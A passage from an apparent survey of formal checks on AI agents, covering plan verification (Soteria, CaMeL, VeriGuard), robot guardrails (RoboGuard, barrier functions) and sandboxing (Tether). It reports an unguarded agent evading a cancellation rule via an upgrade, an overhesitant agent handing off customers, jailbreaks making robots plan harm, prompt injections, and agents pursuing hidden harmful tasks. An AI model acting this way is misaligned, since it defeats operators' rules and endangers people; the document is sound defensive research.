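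LeanGuard's repair program tries to correct rejected calls instead of leaving the correction to the model. It makes small changes to a call and looks for a version that Lean can prove the policy allows. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task permits a smaller sum. It found a repair that Lean proved compliant for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong arguments, taking a median of 2 milliseconds.

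The researchers ran the program on recorded episodes, so no agent has yet used its repairs. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same repair by itself. It succeeded at the task in 16 of those cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often right, although agents that correct themselves may be more likely to succeed anyway.

Of the 88 proved repairs, 64 send a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the policy allows this refund, but a customer who asked for the money elsewhere may not want it. Whether the change respects the customer's intention depends on a separate list of acceptable edits that a person has to write.

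## Experiments that verify the whole plan before the first action

A gate that checks one call at a time can approve every call and still leave the agent with no permitted way to finish. Suppose an airline requires a refund after every cancellation, and the agent must take the refund amount from a reservation lookup. The lookup returns nothing for a cancelled reservation. If the agent cancels before looking up the fare, the cancellation breaks no rule, but the agent must then issue a refund and has no permitted way to do so.

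A shield would avoid such states, but it is hard to compute because the range of tool arguments is unlimited. Verifying one plan is easier because the verifier only has to follow the paths in that plan. Dantas and colleagues, whose main search for studies ended in May 2026, rank the enforcement of safety across whole plans among the field's most important open problems.

### How Soteria checks a plan

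In Soteria, which He and colleagues built, a language model writes each plan in a small language that resembles Python. The plan is a graph of states joined by transitions, and it cannot contain cycles. Each transition can make at most one tool call and may have a guard, which is a condition that the data collected so far must meet. The plan ends in an accepting state if it has completed the task, or in a halting state if it cannot safely continue.

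Take the cancellation plan from their airline example. It checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but omits the required check for flights already flown:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Read the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel, if hours ≤ 24; otherwise Not permitted |
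| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | None | Accepting state |
| Not permitted | None | Halting state |

For each state s, the verifier builds a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. Suppose that a transition with guard g leads from s to s′, and that the contract of the tool it calls guarantees Q about the result. The transition then contributes

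Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

to the formula for s′. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their contributions with "or". In the example, the formula at "Check rules" contains what the contracts guarantee about the reservation and the number of hours. At "Cancel" it also contains hours ≤ 24. The verifier has no actual reservation to look at, so its result covers every reservation that the lookup tool could return under its contract.

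Soteria then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check three things. The first is that every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition, meaning Σ(s) ∧ g must imply that precondition.

The second is progress. Some run must be able to reach each state, and where a state has guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one of them must always hold:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

The example passes because every number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the guards were "less than 24" and "more than 24", a reservation booked exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck, and Dafny would reject the plan. But a halting state counts as a proper ending, so a plan would pass even if it let the agent cancel a flight, find that it can't book the replacement, and stop.

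The third is compliance with the company's policy. For the proof, the verifier adds a step counter, a log for each tool that the rules mention, and a record of which tools' results contributed to each variable. The rule about flown flights becomes a statement about two logs. For every entry i in the cancellation log, the log of flown-flight checks must contain an entry j with

step(j) < step(i), reservation(j) = reservation(i) and result(j) = true.

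Dafny has to prove this at both endings. The rule holds at "Not permitted" because the cancellation log is empty. The proof fails at "Done" because there is one cancellation and no check for flown flights. Soteria reports the broken rule to the model that wrote the plan before any tool has run.

The plan needs a call to the flown-flight tool and, because the tool may return false, a guard that lets the plan continue only if the result is true. The corrected plan has a new state, "Check flown", between "Look up" and "Check age". In He and colleagues' sample run of this plan, the agent tries to cancel straight after the lookup. The system blocks the call and lists the available actions. The agent then checks for flown flights, gets a result of true, finds that the customer booked 12 hours ago, and cancels.

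For longer tasks, the model combines verified sub-plans, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding. The verifier treats each sub-plan as a single tool call with its own contract, so it does not have to recheck the steps inside.

### When the agent departs from the plan

Soteria can run a plan in strict or guided mode. In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at its current state, and only fully verified plans may run. In guided mode, which the experiments used, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but can choose any tool. A monitor adds each proposed call to the record of the run and blocks the call if the extended record would break a rule. For example, if the customer also asks about another reservation, guided mode permits the harmless lookup that strict mode would block.

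Guided mode also lets partly verified plans run. If the model runs out of repair attempts, Soteria uses the plan with the strongest partial verification and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproved. The monitor enforces those rules, but it cannot detect dead ends in advance, and it checks for required actions, such as a refund, only when the task ends.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues used 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from tau2-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, an LLM judge, and two monitors that check rules at run time, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. All runs with Soteria followed the rules, compared with at most 93 percent for any alternative. The table shows the safe success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's.

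| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria averaged 46.9 percent across the twelve results, 1.7 times the 27.5 percent average of the best alternatives. On Toolathlon, the difference is only a few tasks per model. If broken rules are ignored, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2 percent of Toolathlon tasks unguarded and 18.6 percent with Soteria. Many unguarded runs did not count as successes because they broke procedural rules, such as the requirement to read a file back after writing it.

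The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 in retail, and it came mostly from making the agent less hesitant. Without a plan, the agent often gathered all the facts and then transferred the customer to a human, and it made the required change in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one. This baseline may be unusually weak. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a safe success rate of 76.5 percent without a gate in Kamath and colleagues' retail experiment, though that experiment used different rules and settings.

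He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Most of the improvement came with the monitor, which checks calls one at a time. Verification alone prevented only three violations per model, probably because the agents did not follow their plans. No version combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much verification adds to the monitor.

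Sub-plans raised the share of planning rounds that produced a fully verified plan from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

The main results come from one run per task. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with three repair attempts instead of eight, Soteria's safe success rate was 50.8 percent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 percent. The confidence intervals overlap, so Soteria's advantage in safe success is uncertain for this model. The difference in compliance is clearer, with Soteria at 100 percent and AgentSpec at 91.2 percent.

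The compliance figure depends on 98 formulas that a language model drafted. The researchers spent a few hours on each benchmark correcting and completing them, and made further corrections and additions while auditing the results. The monitor enforced the same formulas that defined a violation, so 100 percent compliance shows that enforcement worked but doesn't show that the formulas match the airline's policy.

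At least one published formula is looser than the airline's policy. The airline pays 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. Another formula may permit an evasion that the researchers found in an unguarded run, where the agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which can be cancelled at any time, and then cancelled it. The cancellation formula requires only an earlier lookup showing business class, so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade.

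Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies, which makes conversations expensive. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents using Soteria and 3 to 4 cents using the alternatives. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost 43 cents per task with Soteria and at least 90 cents without it.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

A plan can follow every company procedure and still carry out an attacker's instruction. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by having a model write the plan before any model reads untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model receives only trusted instructions, such as the user's request, and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts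 information from emails, web pages and other untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

One of their examples is a program with three steps:

1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

A planted message can't add a fourth step, because the program is already complete, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and passes these labels on to any value computed from it. Before step 3, a policy function checks the label on the address. If the policy requires a trusted source and the address came from an untrusted one, the interpreter refuses the call, even if the address really is Bob's.

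The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's published code on it. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent choose its calls step by step, finished 59. *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to a different test set-up, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences, because CaMeL sometimes has to write a program for a task, rewrite it after errors, and call the quarantined model several times.

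*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among specialized agents. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a program before seeing the data. In some tasks, only a tool's result showed that another step was needed. In others, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the coordinating program continued as if it were what had been requested.

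On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attackers who adapted had some success against every leading model.

The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent's untrusted data became part of its instructions to another agent. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. It blocked every attack but lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Its guarantee assumes that the interpreter tracks every influence on a value, and the current one misses some. For example, if a program changes a variable only when an email contains a certain word, and the word is absent, the unchanged variable can keep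 its trusted label even though its value depends on the email.

Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a program with branches for everything that might appear. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add steps to the plan, but misleading content on the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch.

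### Adding a proof to CaMeL

CaMeL's policies examine each call separately, so, like other per-call gates, they can miss violations that span several calls. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a finite graph and uses a model checker to test every path against rules written in temporal logic. For example, a rule can require an agent that opens a security ticket to resolve or escalate it later. When a rule fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the program.

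CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often it would help. CaMeLoT also fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that are unavailable before the run, such as who can currently read a file.

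The graph ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats every path as possible, so CaMeLoT can reject a safe program because of a path it would never take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python makes this kind of analysis difficult, and it recommends a language designed for security. CaMeLoT handles only a subset of Python that excludes arbitrary "while" loops.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both completed 42 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Both blocked another 17 for breaking a security policy. In 22 tasks, both allowed the program, but it did not do what the user wanted. Better planning models might reduce these failures. The two systems gave different results on the remaining 16.

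Checking the origin of data doesn't require a fixed plan. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which tracks origins while the agent chooses its calls freely. In recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, its better version lowered the attack success rate from 47.7 to 0.79 percent, left ordinary task success at 72.6 percent, and took 0.16 milliseconds per call. Because the runs were recorded, the test doesn't show how the agents would have continued after a blocked call. The check also misses injections that lead to a harmful call with legitimate arguments. CaMeL prevents such a call if its program doesn't contain it.

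### VeriGuard: proving the gate's code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply formal proof to the gate instead of the plan. An operator writes a security request in ordinary language, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. Before deployment, the system then does the following:

1. A language model writes a policy function in Python and a set of formal conditions that the function must satisfy.
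2. The system looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the operator about them. If nobody is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
3. It generates tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove {P} f {Q}: if condition P holds before the function f runs, then Q holds afterwards. A failed proof leads to another revision.

When the agent is running, the function checks each action, with no further proof. Miculicich and colleagues tested this on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injections and other attacks in ten settings. Attacks succeeded 50 to 64 percent of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. An LLM judge given the same information also stopped every attack, but agents with VeriGuard finished more of their original tasks:

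| Model | Tasks finished, no defence | LLM judge | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

How the system responded to a violation made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, stopping only the suspicious tool call let agents finish 44.6 percent of tasks. Telling the agent which policy it had broken, without stopping the call, raised the completion rate to 62.1 percent but let 11.9 percent of attacks succeed. When the system did both, agents finished 63.3 percent of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

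The formal proof had no measurable effect on attacks in this benchmark. The researchers added VeriGuard's components one by one, and the attack success rate reached zero before they added Nagini. A proof could still matter for inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain. In two tests of access rules, VeriGuard made no errors with a hospital database and was 95 to 97 percent accurate with rules for web agents. In the web agent test, it missed about 1 percent of violations when run on two of the three models.

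The proof covers the function but not its inputs. At run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. In one example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text is a request to email alex@example.com and a person named only as Dona Jhonson. The expected output gives Dona the address dona@example.com, which is not in the text. A correct function would then approve an address that the model guessed. A language model also writes the formal conditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say that a person must check that the conditions express what the operator meant.

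### Whole-plan and per-call checks compared

The studies used different tasks, models and attacks, so their scores don't show which system is best. They also guarantee different things:

| | Soteria | CaMeL | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every path in a fully verified plan obeys the written rules, if the tools meet their contracts | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the program | The policy function satisfies its formal conditions |
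| When it is established | Before the plan's first call | When the privileged model writes the program, before any tool returns data | Once, before deployment |
| Check during the run | Each call against the rules and the record so far | The origin and permitted readers of each argument | Each action, using arguments that a model extracts |
| If something unexpected happens | The agent can improvise, and the monitor checks its calls | The program can follow only the branches it already has | The agent can choose a new action, which the function checks |

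Checking the whole plan is most useful when the steps are familiar and a mistake is hard to reverse, as in a cancellation followed by a refund. It is less useful when the agent must discover what to do along the way, because the plan needs many branches or the agent soon departs from it. Checking each call adapts more easily but gives no warning of a dead end. Soteria uses both, and its results suggest that a verified plan needs a check on each call to keep the agent within the rules.

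Even together, the two checks can miss a change that happens after the agent looks up the facts. Suppose the agent confirms at 9:00 that the passenger has flown no flights, the plane leaves at 9:05, and the customer agrees to the cancellation at 9:10. Soteria's formula requires an earlier check that returned true, and the 9:00 check did, so both the verified plan and the monitor allow the cancellation. A gate that reads the database just before the call, as Reddy and colleagues' gates do, can use the current facts. To prevent the error completely, the cancellation tool would have to check the flight's status and cancel the reservation in a single transaction.

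## Experiments with robots, simulators and dry runs

A database can check a flight's status and cancel the reservation in one step, but a robot can't check and change a room that way. It has to infer the facts from cameras and other sensors, its actions take time, and it can't undo a collision. Several research groups have still added symbolic checks to robots' plans. Others test a plan in a simulator or a temporary copy of the real system and observe the results.

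### Symbolic checks on robot plans

A program can't enforce a rule such as "avoid hazardous areas" until it knows which places on the robot's current map are hazardous. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gives that job to a language model. The model receives the general rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of regions, objects and routes. It never sees the user's request, so an attacker can't address it directly. For each rule, it reasons about the map and writes a formula in temporal logic. If region 3 is a building site, the rule about hazards might become

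G ¬goto(region 3),

which means that the robot must never go to region 3.

An ordinary program then combines the formulas into a finite-state machine and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time. A plan to visit region 1 and then region 3 fails. The algorithm printed in the paper returns the proposed plan if it obeys the formulas. Otherwise it returns the formulas themselves, which restrict the robot but don't give it a new route. The algorithm therefore does less than the researchers describe, which is to produce a plan that follows the proposal as closely as the rules allow.

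Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the robot's planner proposes. The proof doesn't cover how the language model writes the formulas. If the model doesn't treat a hammer as a possible weapon, it writes no formula about the hammer, and the program approves a plan to fetch it for an attack because the plan breaks no formula. The researchers attribute RoboGuard's failures in their tests to missing or wrong formulas.

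The tests used a GPT-4o-based robot planner and three rules covering privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. The researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone or running into a person. They tried each version in three simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wording that gets a robot's model to comply.

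| Attack | Harmful plans carried out, no guard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map and the formulas | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all its safe tasks, but the guard relied heavily on the model's reasoning. In the simulated office building, 4.3 percent of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned before writing its formulas, compared with 12.8 percent when it did not. Making the model's output more random had no effect with reasoning but raised the attack success rate to 25.7 percent without it.

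On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without a guard and with none when RoboGuard was running. The robot also completed ten safe tasks. Even if the 35 trials were independent, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the result doesn't show that RoboGuard works better on a real robot than in simulation.

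A hand-written checker avoids the uncertain translation step but covers less. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses one of about 250 lines of Python for simulated household tasks. The checker tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. Before each action it checks preconditions, much as VAL does in the blocks example. For instance, the robot must have found an object and have a free hand before picking it up, and a container must be open before the robot puts anything in it. When an action fails the check, the language model rewrites only the rest of the current sub-goal. Checking a plan took 0.008 milliseconds on a small onboard computer.

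Bui and colleagues tested the gate on 38 tasks with open models. Across four models, it stopped 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold. For a planner that writes its whole plan at once, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. For three more structured planners, the gains were between 1.6 and 8.1 points and could be due to chance. On a separate benchmark of 305 tasks, the gate made plans from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters somewhat easier to execute but slightly lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter model. It did not make any of these plans more likely to reach the goal.

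The researchers call the blocked actions unsafe, but the gate's main rules catch commands that can't work, such as picking up a potato before opening the fridge, and don't address harm to people. The gate also has little information about the actual room. On harder tasks that combined two or three goals, about 94 percent of steps satisfied their preconditions, yet about half named an object missing from the list of visible objects. Some of those objects may have been inside closed cupboards, but others did not exist.

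In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), one language model chooses actions and a second checks finished runs for failed or wasted steps. The second model then writes rules of the form "whenever this condition holds, do not take that action next", which an ordinary program enforces on later runs. In the game Minecraft, for example, one rule prevents an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe from making another.

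When o3-mini wrote rules for an agent whose actions GPT-4.1 chose, the share of 100 simulated household tasks that the agent completed rose from 47 to 72 percent. Some of this gain may come from retries, because o3-mini wrote rules after a failure and the agent could then try the task again, up to twice. In Minecraft, where the agent had to obtain a diamond, one planner succeeded in four of five runs without the rules and in all five with them. With the rules, its average number of actions fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and its share of failed actions fell from 23 to 4.5 percent. Another planner failed all five runs without the rules, mostly because it kept exploring, and succeeded in all five with them.

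LogicGuard can enforce fixed safety rules, but these experiments used only learned ones. The system deletes any learned rule that has blocked the agent more than a set number of times. This helps the agent recover from a bad rule, but also lets it get past a good one by repeatedly proposing the forbidden action. The results therefore provide evidence about efficiency but little about safety.

### What a symbolic plan leaves out

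All three systems describe the world as a list of facts and treat each action as a single event. A validator that relies on a map can protect only what is on it. In one of the real-robot trials, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about people and let the robot explore. It forbade the robot to approach the person only after the camera had detected them. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have made that rule. If a detector misses 1 percent of people and each shift has 100 independent encounters, it will miss at least one person in 63 percent of shifts.

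The action "go to region 2" also doesn't specify a path, speed or stopping distance, so the robot can obey it by driving slowly around a chair or by hitting the chair. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be the wrong language when safety depends on how the robot moves.

People make the problem harder because they move too. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the example of the command "move forward", which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Even if a gate approves the command correctly, the robot can hit someone who steps in front of it a second later.

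### Guarding the motion itself

Control engineers deal with motion through a separate check between the planner and the motors, which runs many times a second. One common method uses a control barrier function, a formula h that gives every state a number. The number is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The check allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

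Suppose that a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, we can set h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5).

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away and at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. At 0.5 metres away, it must stop. If the planned speed exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes the closest speed that satisfies the condition, so the robot can usually continue with its task.

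This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The robot must be able to slow down as fast as the formula demands, which in this example is 2 metres per second squared at the start. On a slippery floor where it can manage only 0.5, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the person is 2.5 metres away. The designer can avoid this by building the braking distance into h:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b),

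where b is the weakest braking that the designer expects. The measured distance must also be accurate, or the formula must allow for the largest possible error, and the filter must run often enough that little changes between checks.

The guarantee also requires that some command always satisfies the condition. If the person in the first version of the example walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the limit becomes v ≤ (d − 0.5) − 1. At a distance of 1 metre, the robot has to back away at at least 0.5 metres per second. If a wall behind it prevents this, no command satisfies the condition.

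Another method computes reachable sets, which contain every position that a robot or person could occupy within a given time if they stay within known limits on speed and braking. Before each short movement, the controller checks that the robot could complete it and then stop before anyone could reach it. If the next movement fails this test, the robot carries out the stop that the controller has already checked. The Simplex architecture likewise keeps a verified fallback available.

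Take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.1 metres before it reacts and 0.25 metres while braking, and it comes to rest after 0.6 seconds. In that time, a person who moves at no more than 2 metres per second can cover 1.2 metres. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the robot needs a gap of

0.35 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.65 metres

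to be sure of standing still before any contact. The person can still walk into the stationary robot. The guarantee fails if the person runs, the sensor misses them or the brakes are weaker than the controller assumes.

Reachable sets are easy to compute for simple shapes but take a lot of computation for complicated machines. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points with three variables and a trillion with six. Engineers therefore often use a simpler, larger set, which keeps the check sound but makes the robot stop more often.

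Neither method checks the purpose of a movement. A robot can block an emergency exit while moving slowly and keeping its distance from everyone, and it can secretly watch someone without touching them. Bui and colleagues therefore place barrier functions at the level of motion and their own gate at the level of the plan. A robot that takes requests from people needs checks at both levels.

### Simulators as validators

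A simulator lets a validator check consequences that are hard to write as rules. How much a successful run proves depends on what is known beforehand. If the simulator reproduces the system exactly, the starting state is correct and nothing is random, one run is enough to show whether the plan works. VAL's step-by-step check of a classical plan is a simulation of this kind.

When a robot acts, the floor may be slippery, an object may be heavier than expected and a person may turn left or right, so a successful run shows only that the plan did not fail under the conditions in that run. If n independent runs, sampled from the conditions the robot will really meet, produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.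 No number of runs brings this limit to zero, whereas a proof covers every case in the model. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose conditions in which the plan fails.

A digital twin is a simulation of one machine or site, regularly updated from its sensors. It can represent a specific pump's current temperature and wear, which a general pump simulator can't. Its predictions go wrong when the sensor data are old or when something outside the model matters, such as a tool left in the way. A check that relies on a twin can be sound only if the designers know how large the twin's errors can be and add a margin for them.

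The cheapest option is to ask a language model what an action would do. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of stand-ins for the real world, explains that agents need them because real actions can be expensive and hard to undo, and their results are known only afterwards. The survey also warns that a stand-in whose predictions are confident but wrong can be worse than none.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models correctly predict the result of a tool call. Each model received the complete state of a small software system, the proposed call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The right answers came from running the code. The table gives the range across seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 100 calls in each row.

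| Changes to the stored data | Resulting state predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The models nearly always recognised when a call would change nothing, but they seldom predicted every detail of a complicated change correctly. Longer reasoning made little difference. On the 300 calls in the main benchmark that changed something, the models predicted the state correctly 10 to 23 percent of the time without reasoning and 19 to 25 percent with it.

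These scores probably underestimate how useful the predictions would be to a gate. A prediction counts as wrong if any value differs, even a time that the tool reads from the clock, which no model could know. A gate that checks a refund limit needs the right amount but not the time. Newer models may also do better.

Four of the models also wrongly predicted that the tool would reject a call that added three wildlife observations. The reasons they gave appear nowhere in the tool's code, and three of the four called valid latitudes, such as 38.75, invalid. A gate that relied on these predictions would have blocked legitimate work. In another case, a model correctly predicted the analysis of one company's shares but also predicted an analysis of a second company, which nobody had requested.

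A model can also predict a tool's reply correctly while getting the resulting state wrong. For four of the models, when the predicted state was wrong on a call with at least three changes, the predicted reply was still exactly right in 50 to 64 percent of cases. A gate that checked only for a plausible confirmation message would miss these errors. If the tool's code is available, as it was in this experiment, running it on a copy of the data works better than having a model predict the result.

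### Previews of infrastructure changes

Software engineers often preview a change before making it, which they call a dry run. Many companies describe their cloud servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a program such as Terraform changes the cloud to match. Terraform can first compare the files with what already exists and list everything it would create, change or delete. An automated check can then reject any change on the list that breaks a rule, such as a rule against deleting a production database.

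Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, combine several such checks on files that language models write:

1. Terraform checks that the files have the required fields and that references between them work.
2. A policy engine applies rules about matters such as encryption and access from the internet.
3. Another program estimates the price and checks it against the budget.
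4. Terraform previews the change and carries it out in LocalStack, which imitates a commercial cloud on a local computer.
5. For a more realistic test, the system repeats this in a temporary account on the real cloud.

When a check fails, the system turns the error, such as a missing identifier or an unsupported server type, into a specific correction. The paper reports large improvements, but the caption of its main results table describes this system's scores as "placeholder values", so they can't be used as evidence.

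Each kind of dry run misses something. A preview can show that a firewall rule will change without showing that the change will cut off customers. It also can't show values that don't exist until the change has happened, such as identifiers the cloud assigns. A local imitation may accept a request that the real cloud would refuse for lack of capacity. A temporary account has the real cloud's behaviour but lacks the company's data and traffic.

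### Running a command before committing it

Terraform can preview its changes because it was built to predict them. Shell commands generally have no such preview, and no checker can, even in theory, always determine a command's effects from its text. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by running the command first and then deciding whether to keep the results.

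Tether runs each command in a sandbox with a copy-on-write file system. The command can read the computer's real files, but anything it writes goes into a temporary layer. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A policy written in Lean then checks these actions. If the policy allows them all, Tether copies the temporary layer to the real file system. Otherwise, it deletes the layer. A local proxy holds each network request until the policy has checked everything up to that point.

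The policy also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless report to an outside website but not a file that lists the company's servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the policy marked the report as sensitive when the server list was copied over it. A gate that checked only the command's text would have to treat both uploads alike.

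Tether can't track what a program does with data in its memory, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms. For instance, a search through all files opens the secret ones too, and Tether then restricts the agent as though it had read them.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work and sometimes pursue a hidden harmful task. They compared Tether with the automatic safety check in Claude Code, an LLM judge that used Claude Sonnet 5. They tested the judge with and without Tether's policy in its instructions.

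| Check | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| LLM judge, standard rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| LLM judge, with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The judge missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command alone didn't show what the scripts would do. However, these figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues think no formal monitor could catch the harm in 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other, because it depends on what the content means, as with malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. In another 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, the agent used background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet follow in detail.

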